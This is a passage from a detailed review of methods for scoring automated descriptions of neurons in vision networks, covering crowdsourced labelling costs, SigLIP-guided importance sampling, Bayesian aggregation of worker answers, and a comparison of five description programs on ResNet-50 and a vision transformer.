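Including Mechanical Turk's $0.01 fee, a task of 15 images costs $0.06, or $0.004 for one worker's answer about one image. Scoring one description with three answers for each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would cost $600. The last block of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so scoring one description for each would cost about $1.2 million.

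Even with that budget, the labels would be bad for rare concepts. In the 2025 version, the researchers estimated that workers answered incorrectly 13% of the time. At that rate, one worker would correctly tick about 43 of the 50 sea lion pictures and wrongly tick about 6,500 other images. In the 2026 version, their estimate is 23%, which means about 38 correct ticks and 11,500 false ones.

If each worker is wrong 23% of the time and workers err independently, a majority vote of three is still wrong 13.4% of the time. After spending $600, a researcher would have about 6,700 false labels for a concept that appears in 50 images.

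A researcher can save money by showing workers only a subset of informative images. To handle noisy answers, the researcher needs a better way to combine them than a majority vote.

### Why a random sample misses rare concepts

Labeling only a random sample of images saves money, but the sample can miss rare concepts entirely. If a concept is in 50 of 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of those 50. The labels are then all 0, and the correlation is undefined. If the sample contains one, the concept looks more than five times as common as it is.

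These few images matter so much because the correlation weights each image by (cᵢ − μ꜀). For a concept in 0.1% of the images, this weight is 0.999 for an image with the concept and −0.001 for one without it, so at the same activation, an image with the concept contributes about 1,000 times as much to the sum.

Importance sampling deals with this by picking informative images more often and then giving them less weight. Write hᵢ for the term that image i contributes to the correlation, (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ꜀) / (σₐσ꜀). A standard theorem in statistics gives the sampling probabilities that minimize the variance of the estimate:

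q*(i) ∝ |hᵢ|

The correction multiplies each sampled term by pᵢ/qᵢ, where pᵢ = 1/N is the probability of picking image i in an even draw and qᵢ is the probability actually used. With the optimal probabilities, every corrected term has the same size, so it hardly matters which images are drawn. If all the terms also had the same sign, a single image would give the exact answer.

The value of hᵢ depends on whether image i contains the concept, which the researchers don't know before people label the image. They therefore use SigLIP's estimate of cᵢ to choose the images. SigLIP's mistakes at this stage make the final estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the correction uses the actual sampling probabilities.

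That is only true if every image has some chance of being picked, so the final method makes 20% of its draws evenly from the whole dataset:

q(i) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(i) + 0.2 × (1/N)

### A worked example of the correction

Suppose SigLIP flags 200 of the 50,000 images as possibly containing the concept, and these include all 50 that do. To keep the numbers simple, assume that 80% of the draws go to the flagged images in equal shares. (The real method gives each image its own probability, which also depends on the unit's activation.)

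On each draw, the probability of picking a given flagged image is 0.8/200 + 0.2/50,000 ≈ 0.004, so its correction weight is (1/50,000) / 0.004 = 0.005. For any other image, the probability is 0.2/50,000 = 0.000004 and the weight is 5.

In a sample of 180, about 144 images come from the flagged group, and about 36 of those contain the concept. An even draw would produce 0.18 such images on average. Weighting each of the 36 images by 0.005 gives an estimated share of 36 × 0.005 / 180 = 0.001, which is correct. The researchers use the same weights to estimate the average and standard deviation of the labels, and then the correlation.

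The weight of 5 magnifies errors, though. If SigLIP misses an image that contains the concept and the draw includes it, that one image adds 5/180 = 0.028 to an estimate that should be 0.001. This is rare if SigLIP is good at detecting the concept, but a false tick on an unflagged image has the same effect and is common. With an error rate of 23%, one worker would wrongly tick about 8 of the 36 unflagged images, and the estimated share would be about 23%. Importance sampling therefore doesn't help much unless the labels are also more accurate.

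### How sampling does when SigLIP does badly

The researchers tested the sampling in a simulation without label noise. For each of the 2,048 units in the last block of ResNet-50, they chose the ImageNet class or broader category whose labels correlated best with the unit's activations. They calculated the true correlation from all the labels, then estimated it from different samples of 180 images. They measured the relative correlation error, which is the difference between the estimated and true correlations divided by the true correlation.

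The units were also grouped by how well SigLIP detects their concept, measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that SigLIP scores an image with the concept higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Units | Error with random images | Error with SigLIP-guided images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
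| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Guided sampling cuts the error by a factor of more than seven when SigLIP's predictions are almost perfect. When they are close to chance, the two methods do equally well on average. The researchers suggest that guided sampling does no worse in this case because it still picks images with strong activations more often, and these images are informative however SigLIP scores them.

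Random sampling does worst on the concepts that SigLIP detects best, probably because SigLIP is best at specific concepts, such as a single kind of animal, and these are rare in the dataset. The concepts it detects badly may be broad categories, which appear often in a random sample. A concept that is both rare and hard for SigLIP to detect would need a larger sample.

More than half of the units fall into the easiest group, but all of these concepts are ImageNet classes or categories. Automated descriptions also include phrases such as "colorful festive settings", which SigLIP may detect less reliably, and there's no full set of correct labels to test it against. The gain from guided sampling could therefore be smaller for real descriptions than in the table.

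The choice of guide model changed the error only slightly. Replacing SigLIP with the older CLIP raised the error by about 5% of its value, and the newer SigLIP 2 lowered it by about 2%. The researchers also tried sampling without a guide model, with each image's probability proportional to the square of its standardized activation. This did worse than guidance by SigLIP but much better than random sampling, so it is an option for researchers who don't want a guide model to influence which images people see.

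### Combining answers with Bayes' rule

A majority vote counts two ticks out of three as a yes. When the concept is rare, images with two ticks usually don't contain it, because so many images without the concept could have received two ticks by mistake.

Bayes' rule takes this into account. Suppose m workers judge an image and k of them tick it. Let η be the probability that a worker is wrong, and β the prior probability that the image contains the concept. Then

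P(present | answers) = A / (A + B)

- A = (1 − η)ᵏ × ηᵐ⁻ᵏ × β, the probability that the concept is present and the workers answer this way
- B = ηᵏ × (1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β), the probability that it is absent and they answer this way

If two of three workers tick an image, the 2025 version's error rate of 13% and the 2026 version's prior of 0.05 give A = 0.87² × 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.0049 (concept present) and B = 0.13² × 0.87 × 0.95 = 0.0140 (concept absent). The probability that the concept is present is 0.0049 / (0.0049 + 0.0140) = 0.26, so the image probably doesn't contain it.

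| Ticks out of three | Majority vote | Bayes, 13% error | Bayes, 23% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | less than 0.001 | 0.001 |

At the error rate from the final study, an image with three ticks out of three still has a one in three chance of not containing the concept. The researchers use the probability that the concept is present as the label cᵢ, without rounding it to yes or no. An image with three ticks therefore counts more than four times as much as one with two, whereas a majority vote treats them the same.

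Bayes' rule gets more information out of the same answers. Suppose a concept is in 5% of the images and three workers with an error rate of 23% judge each image independently. Noise would then limit a perfect description to a score of 0.42 with a majority vote, 0.44 with averaging, and 0.58 with Bayes' rule. Averaging would need six or seven workers per image to match the score that Bayes' rule reaches with three.

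Bayes' rule also reduces the damage from false ticks on unflagged images. The average label of an image without the concept is 0.23 with one worker, 0.13 with a majority vote of three, and 0.03 with Bayes' rule. This is why the two techniques work much better together. *Beyond Top Activations* reports a simulation with 23% label noise in which matching the accuracy of the combined techniques took 25 times as many answers with Bayes' rule and random images, and 40 times as many with majority votes and random images. Bayes' rule alone therefore reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of only 1.6.

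### Where the prior comes from

The single prior of 0.05 can't be right for every image and description, because "animal" fits far more images than "sea lion" does. SigLIP also picks images that are likely to contain the concept, so the concept often appears in far more than 5% of the images workers see.

The choice of prior matters little in practice. The researchers tried different priors on the pilot data, and those between 0.02 and 0.2 all worked well. Their explanation is that changing the prior mostly scales all the labels by a similar factor, which doesn't change a correlation.

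The alternative is to use SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior. At a worker error rate of 23%, an image ticked by two of three workers gets a label of 0.83 if SigLIP gives it a 60% chance of containing the concept, but only 0.03 if SigLIP gives it a 1% chance. In the second case, ticks from all three workers would raise the label only to 0.27.

With the SigLIP prior, the result can contradict a unanimous vote by the workers. That's reasonable if SigLIP is more reliable than they are, as it may well be for dog breeds. But the result is no longer a purely human judgement, and if SigLIP matches a description to different images than people do, the score will depend mostly on SigLIP's matches. The researchers therefore report results with both priors, and the scores differ a lot. For instance, CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of the vision transformer average 0.09 with the fixed prior and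 0.16 with SigLIP's.

The formula also assumes that workers make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every image. The pilot data are inconsistent with this assumption. With independent, uniform errors at a rate of 23%, Fleiss's kappa could be at most (1 − 2 × 0.23)² = 0.29, which it would reach when a concept is in half of the images, but the workers' kappa was 0.395.

The workers therefore agree with each other more than the model predicts. They may have made the same mistakes on difficult images, in which case three ticks are weaker evidence than the formula implies. Errors in the ImageNet labels may also explain some or all of the extra agreement, in which case the workers' true error rate is below 23%.

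### Testing the method on real workers

Like the simulation, the pilot used the ImageNet classes and categories that best fit each unit as descriptions, so the researchers could calculate the true correlation. In the 2026 version, nine workers judged each of 600 images for each of ten ResNet-50 units, giving 54,000 answers. The researchers then drew smaller sets of images and workers from this pool and measured how far the resulting correlations were from the true ones.

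They used the results to decide how to split the main study's budget between more images and more answers per image. With a larger budget, it was better to have more workers judge each image. At about $2.20 per description, having three workers judge each of 180 images (3 × 180 × $0.004 = $2.16) was among the best choices for both priors.

The main study covered 100 units in ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, with descriptions from five programs. This makes 1,000 descriptions, 540,000 answers and a total cost of $2,160. The two versions of the study compare as follows:

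| | June 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 5 units, 300 images each | 10 units, 600 images each |
| Workers' error rate | 13% | 23% |
| Main study, per description | 2 workers, 90 images | 3 workers, 180 images |
| Cost per description | $0.72 | $2.16 |
| Expected error, fixed prior | 16% | 25% |
| Expected error, SigLIP prior | 12% | 20% |
| Claimed saving | 150 times | 40 times |

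The final study spent three times as much on each description, but its expected error was still larger, most likely because the second pilot gave a more realistic picture of the workers. The researchers had picked five units with clear concepts, such as lizards, for the first pilot. They also looked for fairly unambiguous classes for the second, but a set of ten units is more likely to include difficult ones.

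The claimed savings changed too. In the 2025 version, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that guided sampling needed 30 times fewer images and Bayes' rule 5 times fewer answers, which together would cut the cost from $108,000 to $720. *Rethinking crowdsourced evaluation of neuron explanations*, a workshop poster by Oikarinen on the same work, reports a cost reduction of about 60 times, from $45,000 to $800. The abstract of *Beyond Top Activations* reports using about 13 times fewer images and 3 times fewer answers per image, which together reduce the cost about 40 times, from about $90,000 to $2,160.

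The size of the saving depends on how noisy the workers are and how much accuracy the researcher wants, so the exact factor won't apply to other studies. The saving is measured against a study that reaches the same accuracy with random images and majority votes, not against labelling the whole dataset, which would cost $600,000 for 1,000 descriptions. Still, all three estimates put the saving at a factor of at least 40, and without it the study would have been too expensive for most research groups.

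Having people mark which images contain the concept costs $2.16 per description, about 14 times the $0.15 that Oikarinen and Weng paid to have three workers rate a CLIP-Dissect description against the neuron's top images. But marking measures both recall and precision.

An expected error of 20% means that a description with a true correlation of 0.20 would typically be estimated at around 0.16 or 0.24. This is too imprecise to choose between two similar descriptions of one unit. It's less of a problem when comparing programs over 100 units, because random errors largely average out, though systematic errors remain, such as label noise shifting correlations towards zero.

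### When people are worth paying

SigLIP can also do all the labeling without people. It estimates whether each image contains the concept, and the researchers correlate these estimates with the activations. Running SigLIP on all 50,000 images takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and the results can be reused for every description.

The researchers used the pilot data to compare this with human answers. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 answers per description combined with the fixed prior, or 100 answers combined with the SigLIP prior. Which method is best therefore depends on the budget:

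| Answers per description | Cost per description | Most accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Less than $0.40 | SigLIP alone |
| 100 to 1,000 | $0.40 to $4 | Workers with the SigLIP prior |
| More than 1,000 | More than $4 | Workers with the fixed prior |

The main study collected 540 answers per description, so it falls in the middle range. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that the error of SigLIP alone is about 15% higher than that of the human study. If the human study's error is 20%, SigLIP's would be about 23%. The free automatic score from SigLIP would then be slightly more accurate than the purely human score, which has an error of 25% when the same 540 answers are used with the fixed prior.

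The researchers nevertheless call human evaluation the gold standard. The pilot supports this only for budgets above about 1,000 answers, where more answers keep reducing the workers' random errors. Rerunning SigLIP doesn't help because it repeats the same errors. With enough answers, the SigLIP prior becomes a disadvantage because it biases the labels towards SigLIP's mistakes. Even the "purely human" scores in this comparison relied on SigLIP to choose the images.

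These thresholds probably favour SigLIP. The pilot counted an answer as correct if it matched the ImageNet labels, and SigLIP is very good at recognising ImageNet classes. Ordinary people often can't tell similar breeds of dog apart, but they have no trouble with "colorful festive settings". If SigLIP does worse on such descriptions, it would be worth paying people at a smaller budget. The pilot couldn't test this because it could only use concepts with known labels.

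Using better-paid or better-trained people would also change how many answers a study needs. The three researchers who marked pilot images agreed with each other far more than the workers did. If the researchers' error rate were 5%, two ticks out of three would give a probability of 0.5 with the fixed prior, and three would give 0.997. Such people cost more per answer, but the same accuracy would take far fewer answers. For descriptions from a specialist field, such as medical images, the researchers recommend experts anyway, because combining answers cannot supply knowledge that none of the workers have.

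Descriptions with more concepts cost more to score. For a formula such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, the researchers would need separate labels for "dog" and "cat", and would then correlate the weighted sum with the activations. That doubles the price to $4.32, and a formula with five concepts would cost $10.80. The main study therefore included only single-concept descriptions. The researchers scored longer ones with SigLIP alone, using rules from probability theory for the logical operators. For example, if SigLIP gives an image a 0.5 chance of containing snow and 0.4 of containing a husky, "snow or a husky" gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

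The simulation and the pilot also did not test bad descriptions. Both used the ImageNet concept that fit each unit best, but programs sometimes write descriptions unrelated to the unit. The true correlation is then close to zero, and a relative error of 20% no longer means much, because any fixed amount of noise is large compared with such a small correlation. A test with deliberately wrong descriptions, like the random words that Oikarinen and Weng gave their raters, would show how far above zero such descriptions can score by chance.

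## How captioning, CLIP-based and agentic methods rank under human judgement

The main study in *Beyond Top Activations* used the marking task to compare five programs on 100 random units from the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 from layer 11 of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Both networks had been trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Each program described a unit with a single concept, so Linear Explanations could give "dog" or "cat" but not a formula combining them.

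### How the researchers chose the five programs

The budget didn't allow for every program, so the researchers first scored eight candidates with SigLIP alone. These are the average correlations between the units' activations and SigLIP's estimates of where each concept appears:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, fitted to SigLIP's labels | 0.241 | 0.297 |
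| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| Linear Explanations, fitted to class labels | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |

Network Dissection and MILAN came last on both networks, so the researchers left them out of the human study, in which workers marked images for each method. The researchers also left out the second version of Linear Explanations. MILAN was the only candidate trained on human captions of units. Of the methods in the human study, Describe-and-Dissect was the closest to a captioning method.

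The two lowest-ranked methods require an activation map, but the transformer units give a single number, so the researchers copied that number to every position. They acknowledge that this isn't the intended use and may partly explain the low scores. Oikarinen and colleagues add that Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes, because Broden lacks many of the animal species that units in the late layers of ImageNet networks respond to.

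### The scores

The workers' answers can be combined by majority vote, by Bayes' rule with a fixed prior of 0.05, or by Bayes' rule with SigLIP's estimate as the prior. The table gives the average correlation over 100 units and its standard error.

| Method | ResNet-50, majority | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, majority | Transformer, fixed prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
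|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.122 ± 0.011 | 0.126 ± 0.011 | 0.180 ± 0.008 | 0.121 ± 0.015 | 0.102 ± 0.012 | 0.245 ± 0.021 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 ± 0.010 | 0.102 ± 0.009 | 0.136 ± 0.008 | 0.104 ± 0.016 | 0.093 ± 0.014 | 0.157 ± 0.017 |
| INVERT | 0.098 ± 0.010 | 0.098 ± 0.010 | 0.147 ± 0.005 | 0.075 ± 0.016 | 0.064 ± 0.014 | 0.117 ± 0.020 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.098 ± 0.010 | 0.101 ± 0.008 | 0.118 ± 0.007 | 0.083 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.013 | 0.090 ± 0.016 |
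| MAIA | 0.083 ± 0.010 | 0.088 ± 0.010 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.072 ± 0.013 | 0.056 ± 0.012 | 0.126 ± 0.017 |

With the SigLIP prior, the average correlations over both networks are 0.213 for Linear Explanations, 0.146 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.132 for INVERT, 0.113 for MAIA and 0.104 for Describe-and-Dissect. Even the highest of these is low. A correlation of 0.213 means that the presence of the described concept accounts for less than 5% of the variation in a unit's activation, although noise in the labels makes the measured correlation lower than the real one.

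Linear Explanations comes first in all six columns. Only the top of the ranking is consistent, although the researchers describe the order of the methods as quite consistent overall. Describe-and-Dissect moves from last place to third with the fixed prior. The averages over both networks are then 0.114 for Linear Explanations, 0.098 for the second-place method, 0.085 for Describe-and-Dissect, 0.081 for INVERT and 0.072 for MAIA.

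For the transformer, the order of the last three methods depends on the prior. With the SigLIP prior, they are MAIA, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect, in that order, which is also the order SigLIP gave without any human answers. With the fixed prior, the order is reversed, and the differences between the three are no larger than the standard errors. The workers' answers alone therefore can't separate them, and their order with the SigLIP prior probably comes mostly from SigLIP.

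### Is the winner's lead real?

The researchers tested the lead of Linear Explanations over each rival with a two-sample t-test, which asks how often chance alone would produce such a gap. They reported these p-values:

| Rival | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, fixed prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.060 | 0.002 | 0.430 | 0.004 |
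| INVERT | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.020 | below 0.001 | 0.043 | below 0.001 |
| MAIA | 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |

At the usual 0.05 threshold, every lead is significant except the two over CLIP-Dissect with the fixed prior. So when SigLIP doesn't contribute to the labels, the study doesn't establish which of the top two programs is better.

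Some of Linear Explanations' other leads may be weaker than they appear in the table, because the p-values don't quite match the published averages and standard errors. For INVERT on ResNet-50 with the fixed prior, those figures give a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, not 0.008. For Describe-and-Dissect on the same network, they give about 0.07, not 0.02. Rounding is too small to explain these differences. Both p-values would still be below 0.05 in a one-sided test, which checks only whether Linear Explanations is better.

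If all five programs described the same units, comparing their scores unit by unit would be better than a two-sample test because it removes the differences between easy and hard units. The lead over CLIP-Dissect might then become significant, or turn out to come from a few units.

With the fixed prior, Linear Explanations leads CLIP-Dissect by an average of 0.016 across the two networks, with a standard error of about 0.012. In the smaller 2025 study, Oikarinen and colleagues also found a lead, of 0.028 on each network with a fixed prior, and the standard error of the average is about 0.015. Linear Explanations is probably better than CLIP-Dissect on these layers, but the human evidence for this is modest.

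### SigLIP on both sides of the test

The larger leads with the SigLIP prior would settle the question if SigLIP were neutral. But Linear Explanations chose its concepts by fitting SigLIP's labels to the units' activations. SigLIP also selected the five finalists, guided the choice of images and supplied the prior. (The researchers used a different size of SigLIP for the sampling and the prior than for Linear Explanations, but models from one family may well make similar mistakes.)

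Suppose a unit responds to blue water, and SigLIP assigns a high probability of "surfing" to any picture of blue water, with or without a surfer. Linear Explanations may then pick "surfing" as the description, because SigLIP's labels for that word closely follow the unit's activations. Suppose also that three workers label a picture of an empty blue sea, and one ticks "surfing" by mistake. With the fixed prior and an error rate of 23%, the picture gets a label of 0.02. If the prior is instead a SigLIP probability of 90%, the label is 0.73. SigLIP's error would then both lead to the wrong description and raise its score.

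CLIP-Dissect and the other methods could benefit from SigLIP's mistakes only by chance. Linear Explanations is more likely to benefit from them because it searches many concepts for the one that best fits SigLIP's labels.

The score changes are partly consistent with this worry. On the transformer, switching from the fixed prior to SigLIP's multiplies the score of Linear Explanations by 2.4, CLIP-Dissect's by 1.7 and Describe-and-Dissect's by 1.3. But on ResNet-50, INVERT gains most, and it doesn't use SigLIP. INVERT picks its descriptions from ImageNet's classes, which SigLIP recognises very well, so the prior probably removes many of the workers' errors on them. A higher score with the SigLIP prior can therefore reflect more accurate labels as well as bias.

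To check whether the ranking depended on the choice of model, the researchers recalculated the scores with SigLIP 2 as the prior. The order stayed the same, with averages of 0.219 for Linear Explanations, 0.155 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.137 for INVERT, 0.120 for MAIA and 0.114 for Describe-and-Dissect. This rules out the possibility that the ranking is a quirk of one model. It is weaker evidence against circularity, because SigLIP 2 is the successor to SigLIP and may share many of its errors. Using CLIP as the prior would raise the same concern, since it could favour CLIP-Dissect. DINOv3, which the researchers tried as a guide for choosing images, would be a more neutral prior because it belongs to neither family.

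Their other check repeats Bai and colleagues' experiment, which uses descriptions to find ResNet-50 units that can detect classes from other datasets. A score of 0.5 is chance. This check scores the descriptions without using SigLIP or human answers.

| Classes from | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
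| CIFAR-100 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations leads on all three datasets, which is the best evidence that its advantage isn't just an effect of scoring with SigLIP. But it leads CLIP-Dissect by only 0.001 on Places365, and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. The task also suits methods that pick from a list of concepts, because a short label such as "truck" can match a class name exactly, while a phrase about trucks may be further from it even if it describes the unit better. MAIA is missing, presumably because it had described only 100 of the layer's 2,048 units.

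A more direct test would be to mark images for the version of Linear Explanations fitted to class labels, which uses the same regression without SigLIP. In the SigLIP-only scoring, this version scored much higher than CLIP-Dissect on the transformer and slightly lower on ResNet-50. If it also did well with the fixed prior, the regression would be responsible for the method's good results. Testing 200 more descriptions at $2.16 each would cost $432.

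### Why the language-model programs trailed

Oikarinen and colleagues were somewhat surprised that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect didn't beat simpler programs, and they offer two reasons. First, both programs concentrate on images that activate a unit strongly, so their descriptions can be too specific to cover weaker activations. Second, they are less consistent, describing some units excellently and others poorly. For unit 1126 in ResNet-50, MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was better than the other programs' descriptions, but for other units, descriptions from such programs were too specific or missed the concept.

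The first reason fits what is known about such units. Unit 108 in ResNet-50 activates for both trains and invertebrates, so a program given only one of the two among the most strongly activating images will leave out the other. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* similarly argues, more generally, that labelling from extreme activations gives a good approximation for many purposes but misses information carried by activations at other levels.

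Covering the whole activation range isn't enough by itself, however. Clustered Compositional Explanations, a successor to Compositional Explanations, divides each unit's activations into five ranges and writes a separate logical formula for each. With up to 15 concepts per unit, it scored 0.151 on ResNet-50 with SigLIP labels, below the 0.190 that CLIP-Dissect reached with one word. The main problem may be that its concepts come from Broden. INVERT also compares images from the whole dataset, but its score depends only on how the images rank by activation, and it tends to favour concepts that are too narrow. Linear Explanations fits the full range and uses a vocabulary that suits these layers.

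The second reason has less support. With 100 units, the standard deviation of a method's scores is ten times its standard error. On ResNet-50 with the fixed prior, the standard deviation is about 0.08 for Describe-and-Dissect, 0.10 for MAIA and 0.11 for Linear Explanations. The language-model programs' scores are therefore no more variable in absolute terms than those of Linear Explanations. MAIA's scores vary more relative to their low average, but rating noise contributes to all these figures, so they are weak evidence about the quality of individual descriptions.

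The choice of language model also matters. The researchers ran Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They argue that this did no harm because Bai and colleagues had found the older Llama 2 better than GPT-3.5 Turbo for this task. But that finding was mixed, since Llama 2 had a slightly lower BERTScore.

For MAIA, the researchers replaced the original GPT-4 vision model with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was cheaper and performed better. The open models they tried first often failed to write code that ran, or lost track of the images in a long prompt. Even with GPT-4o, the first run gave no description for about 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 units and 20 of the 100 transformer units, so the researchers ran those again. Some final answers were still unusable, such as "Undetermined Selectivity". A fair assessment of MAIA in 2024 should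 include these failures, but a better model might avoid them without any change to the method.

### Cost and running time

The programs that use language models are also the slowest. The researchers estimate these times for describing all 2,048 units in the last block of ResNet-50 on one graphics card:

| Method | Approximate time for the whole layer | Time per unit |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 5 minutes | 0.15 seconds |
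| Linear Explanations, INVERT, Network Dissection, MILAN | 1 hour each | 2 seconds |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 55 hours | 1.6 minutes |
| MAIA | 255 hours | 7.5 minutes |

Running MAIA also means paying for the model behind it. At $65 for 100 units, the whole layer would cost about $1,300. The transformer's layer, with 3,072 units at $1.16 each, would cost about $3,600. MAIA took roughly 3,000 times as long as CLIP-Dissect and scored lower under every rule for combining the answers.

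With SigLIP doing the labelling, longer descriptions raised the score of Linear Explanations on ResNet-50 from 0.241 to 0.377. They averaged 4.7 concepts per unit, and the method still took about an hour. INVERT with three concepts reached 0.234 but took 24 hours, and on the transformer its score fell from 0.134 to 0.110. The gain for Linear Explanations is larger than most of the gaps between the five programs, but workers judged only the single-concept versions. SigLIP supplied both the training labels and the scores for the longer descriptions, so the concern about circularity applies fully to them.

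### How the ranking changes with the task

The next table puts these results beside the earlier comparisons.

| Task | Study | Units | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write captions, BERTScore compares | Hernandez and colleagues | AlexNet, ResNet-152 | MILAN, Network Dissection, Compositional Explanations |
| People write captions, BERTScore compares | Bai and colleagues | ResNet-152 | Describe-and-Dissect, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect |
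| People rate descriptions against top images | Bai and colleagues | ResNet-50, all four blocks | Describe-and-Dissect, CLIP-Dissect, MILAN, Network Dissection |
| People mark images, fixed prior | *Beyond Top Activations* | ResNet-50, last block; transformer | Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, INVERT, MAIA |
| People mark images, SigLIP prior | *Beyond Top Activations* | ResNet-50, last block | Linear Explanations, INVERT, CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA |
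| People mark images, SigLIP prior | *Beyond Top Activations* | Transformer | Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect, MAIA, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect |

Only Describe-and-Dissect and CLIP-Dissect appear in both the rating study, where people look at top images, and the marking study, where workers mark images from the whole dataset. The safest conclusion is that Describe-and-Dissect's large lead in the ratings disappears in the marking study. On ResNet-50 with the fixed prior, CLIP-Dissect scores 0.102 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.101. In the 2025 version, Describe-and-Dissect was slightly ahead in the same comparison, at 0.158 to 0.150. CLIP-Dissect is clearly ahead only on the transformer with the SigLIP prior.

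The change of task alone could produce this result. For a rare concept and a unit that is either on or off, the correlation is close to √(recall × precision). For example, a unit might be active on 1,000 of 50,000 images. One program writes a detailed phrase that fits all ten top images but only 100 of the active images and no inactive ones, which gives a recall of 0.1, a precision of 1 and a correlation of about 0.32. Another writes a broader word that fits seven of the top ten, half of all the active images and 500 inactive ones, which gives a recall and precision of 0.5 and a correlation of about 0.5. Raters who see the top ten would prefer the detailed phrase, but the broader word would score higher under marking.

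The two studies also differed in other ways. The ratings covered all four blocks of ResNet-50, while the marking study covered only the last one. That probably isn't the main reason Describe-and-Dissect lost its lead, because it got good ratings in the last block too. The rating study also drew its top images from a larger collection that included Broden, and it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the marking study used Llama 3.1. If Llama wrote weaker descriptions, that could explain some of the lost lead.

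The researchers could separate these causes by asking workers to rate the existing descriptions against each unit's top images. Three ratings for each of the 500 ResNet-50 descriptions, at $0.05 per rating, would cost $75 before fees. If Describe-and-Dissect ranked first again with the same units and text, the task would be the cause. If it didn't, the layer or the language model would be a more likely cause.

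The order of MILAN and Network Dissection depends even more on the test. MILAN is clearly ahead when the two are scored against human captions, which resemble its training data. In the ratings, MILAN is slightly ahead on ResNet-50 and behind on ResNet-18. In the SigLIP-only scoring, Network Dissection is ahead on both networks.

### Newer models and sparse autoencoders

The ranking might also differ for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few active at a time. Each feature is meant to respond to one thing. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that language-model programs might do better on such features, because the images that activate a feature most strongly would be more representative of all the images that activate it. That would help with recall, but a program could still write "animal" for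 a feature that responds only to ibex.

It is uncertain whether each of these features responds to only one thing. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* with a score adapted from language research. They split each image into patches and captioned every patch. They then gave a language model the captions and activations for five of a feature's top images, and it proposed a concept. A language model used that concept to predict the activations on the patches of five other top images and five random ones. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

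Chiaburu and colleagues validated their score in a user study and compared it with established measures of how interpretable a sparse autoencoder is. The established measures didn't correlate with the new score or with one another, so a good value on one of them doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's features are easy to describe. The new score relies on a mix of top and random images. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, evaluation with a similar mix often failed to detect descriptions that were too generic.

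Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match features to concepts that people have already annotated, and allow several features to stand for one concept. They check each match with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. A feature matched to that attribute should respond differently to the two images. The method tests the autoencoder rather than a program that writes descriptions, but the paired images could also show whether a description names the right attribute.

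*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) comes closer to comparing descriptions, with a recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra, as the judge. The model receives an explanation of a feature and predicts which of two images activates the feature more. The explanation can be text or a set of images, such as the images that activate the feature most, either alone or with those that activate it least. The benchmark uses 1,000 features, with five pairs of images for each. It excludes features that are active on many images, which are probably the ones that top images explain worst.

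People could do the same task, and comparing their choices with the model's would show whether a description that helps GPT-5.6-Terra also helps a human reader. The marking task would also work unchanged on sparse autoencoder features, since it only needs an activation for each image. Comparing five programs on 100 features would cost $1,080 at the 2026 price, plus the cost of running an agent such as MAIA on a current model.

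## Whether human labels are a trustworthy ground truth

A person who captions a unit's top images describes what those images have in common, but a researcher wants to know which property makes the unit fire. These can differ even if the captioner makes no mistake. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images would probably show birds, so they would also share beaks, claws and a background of leaves or sky. A captioner could accurately label these images "birds" and still misidentify what the unit responds to.

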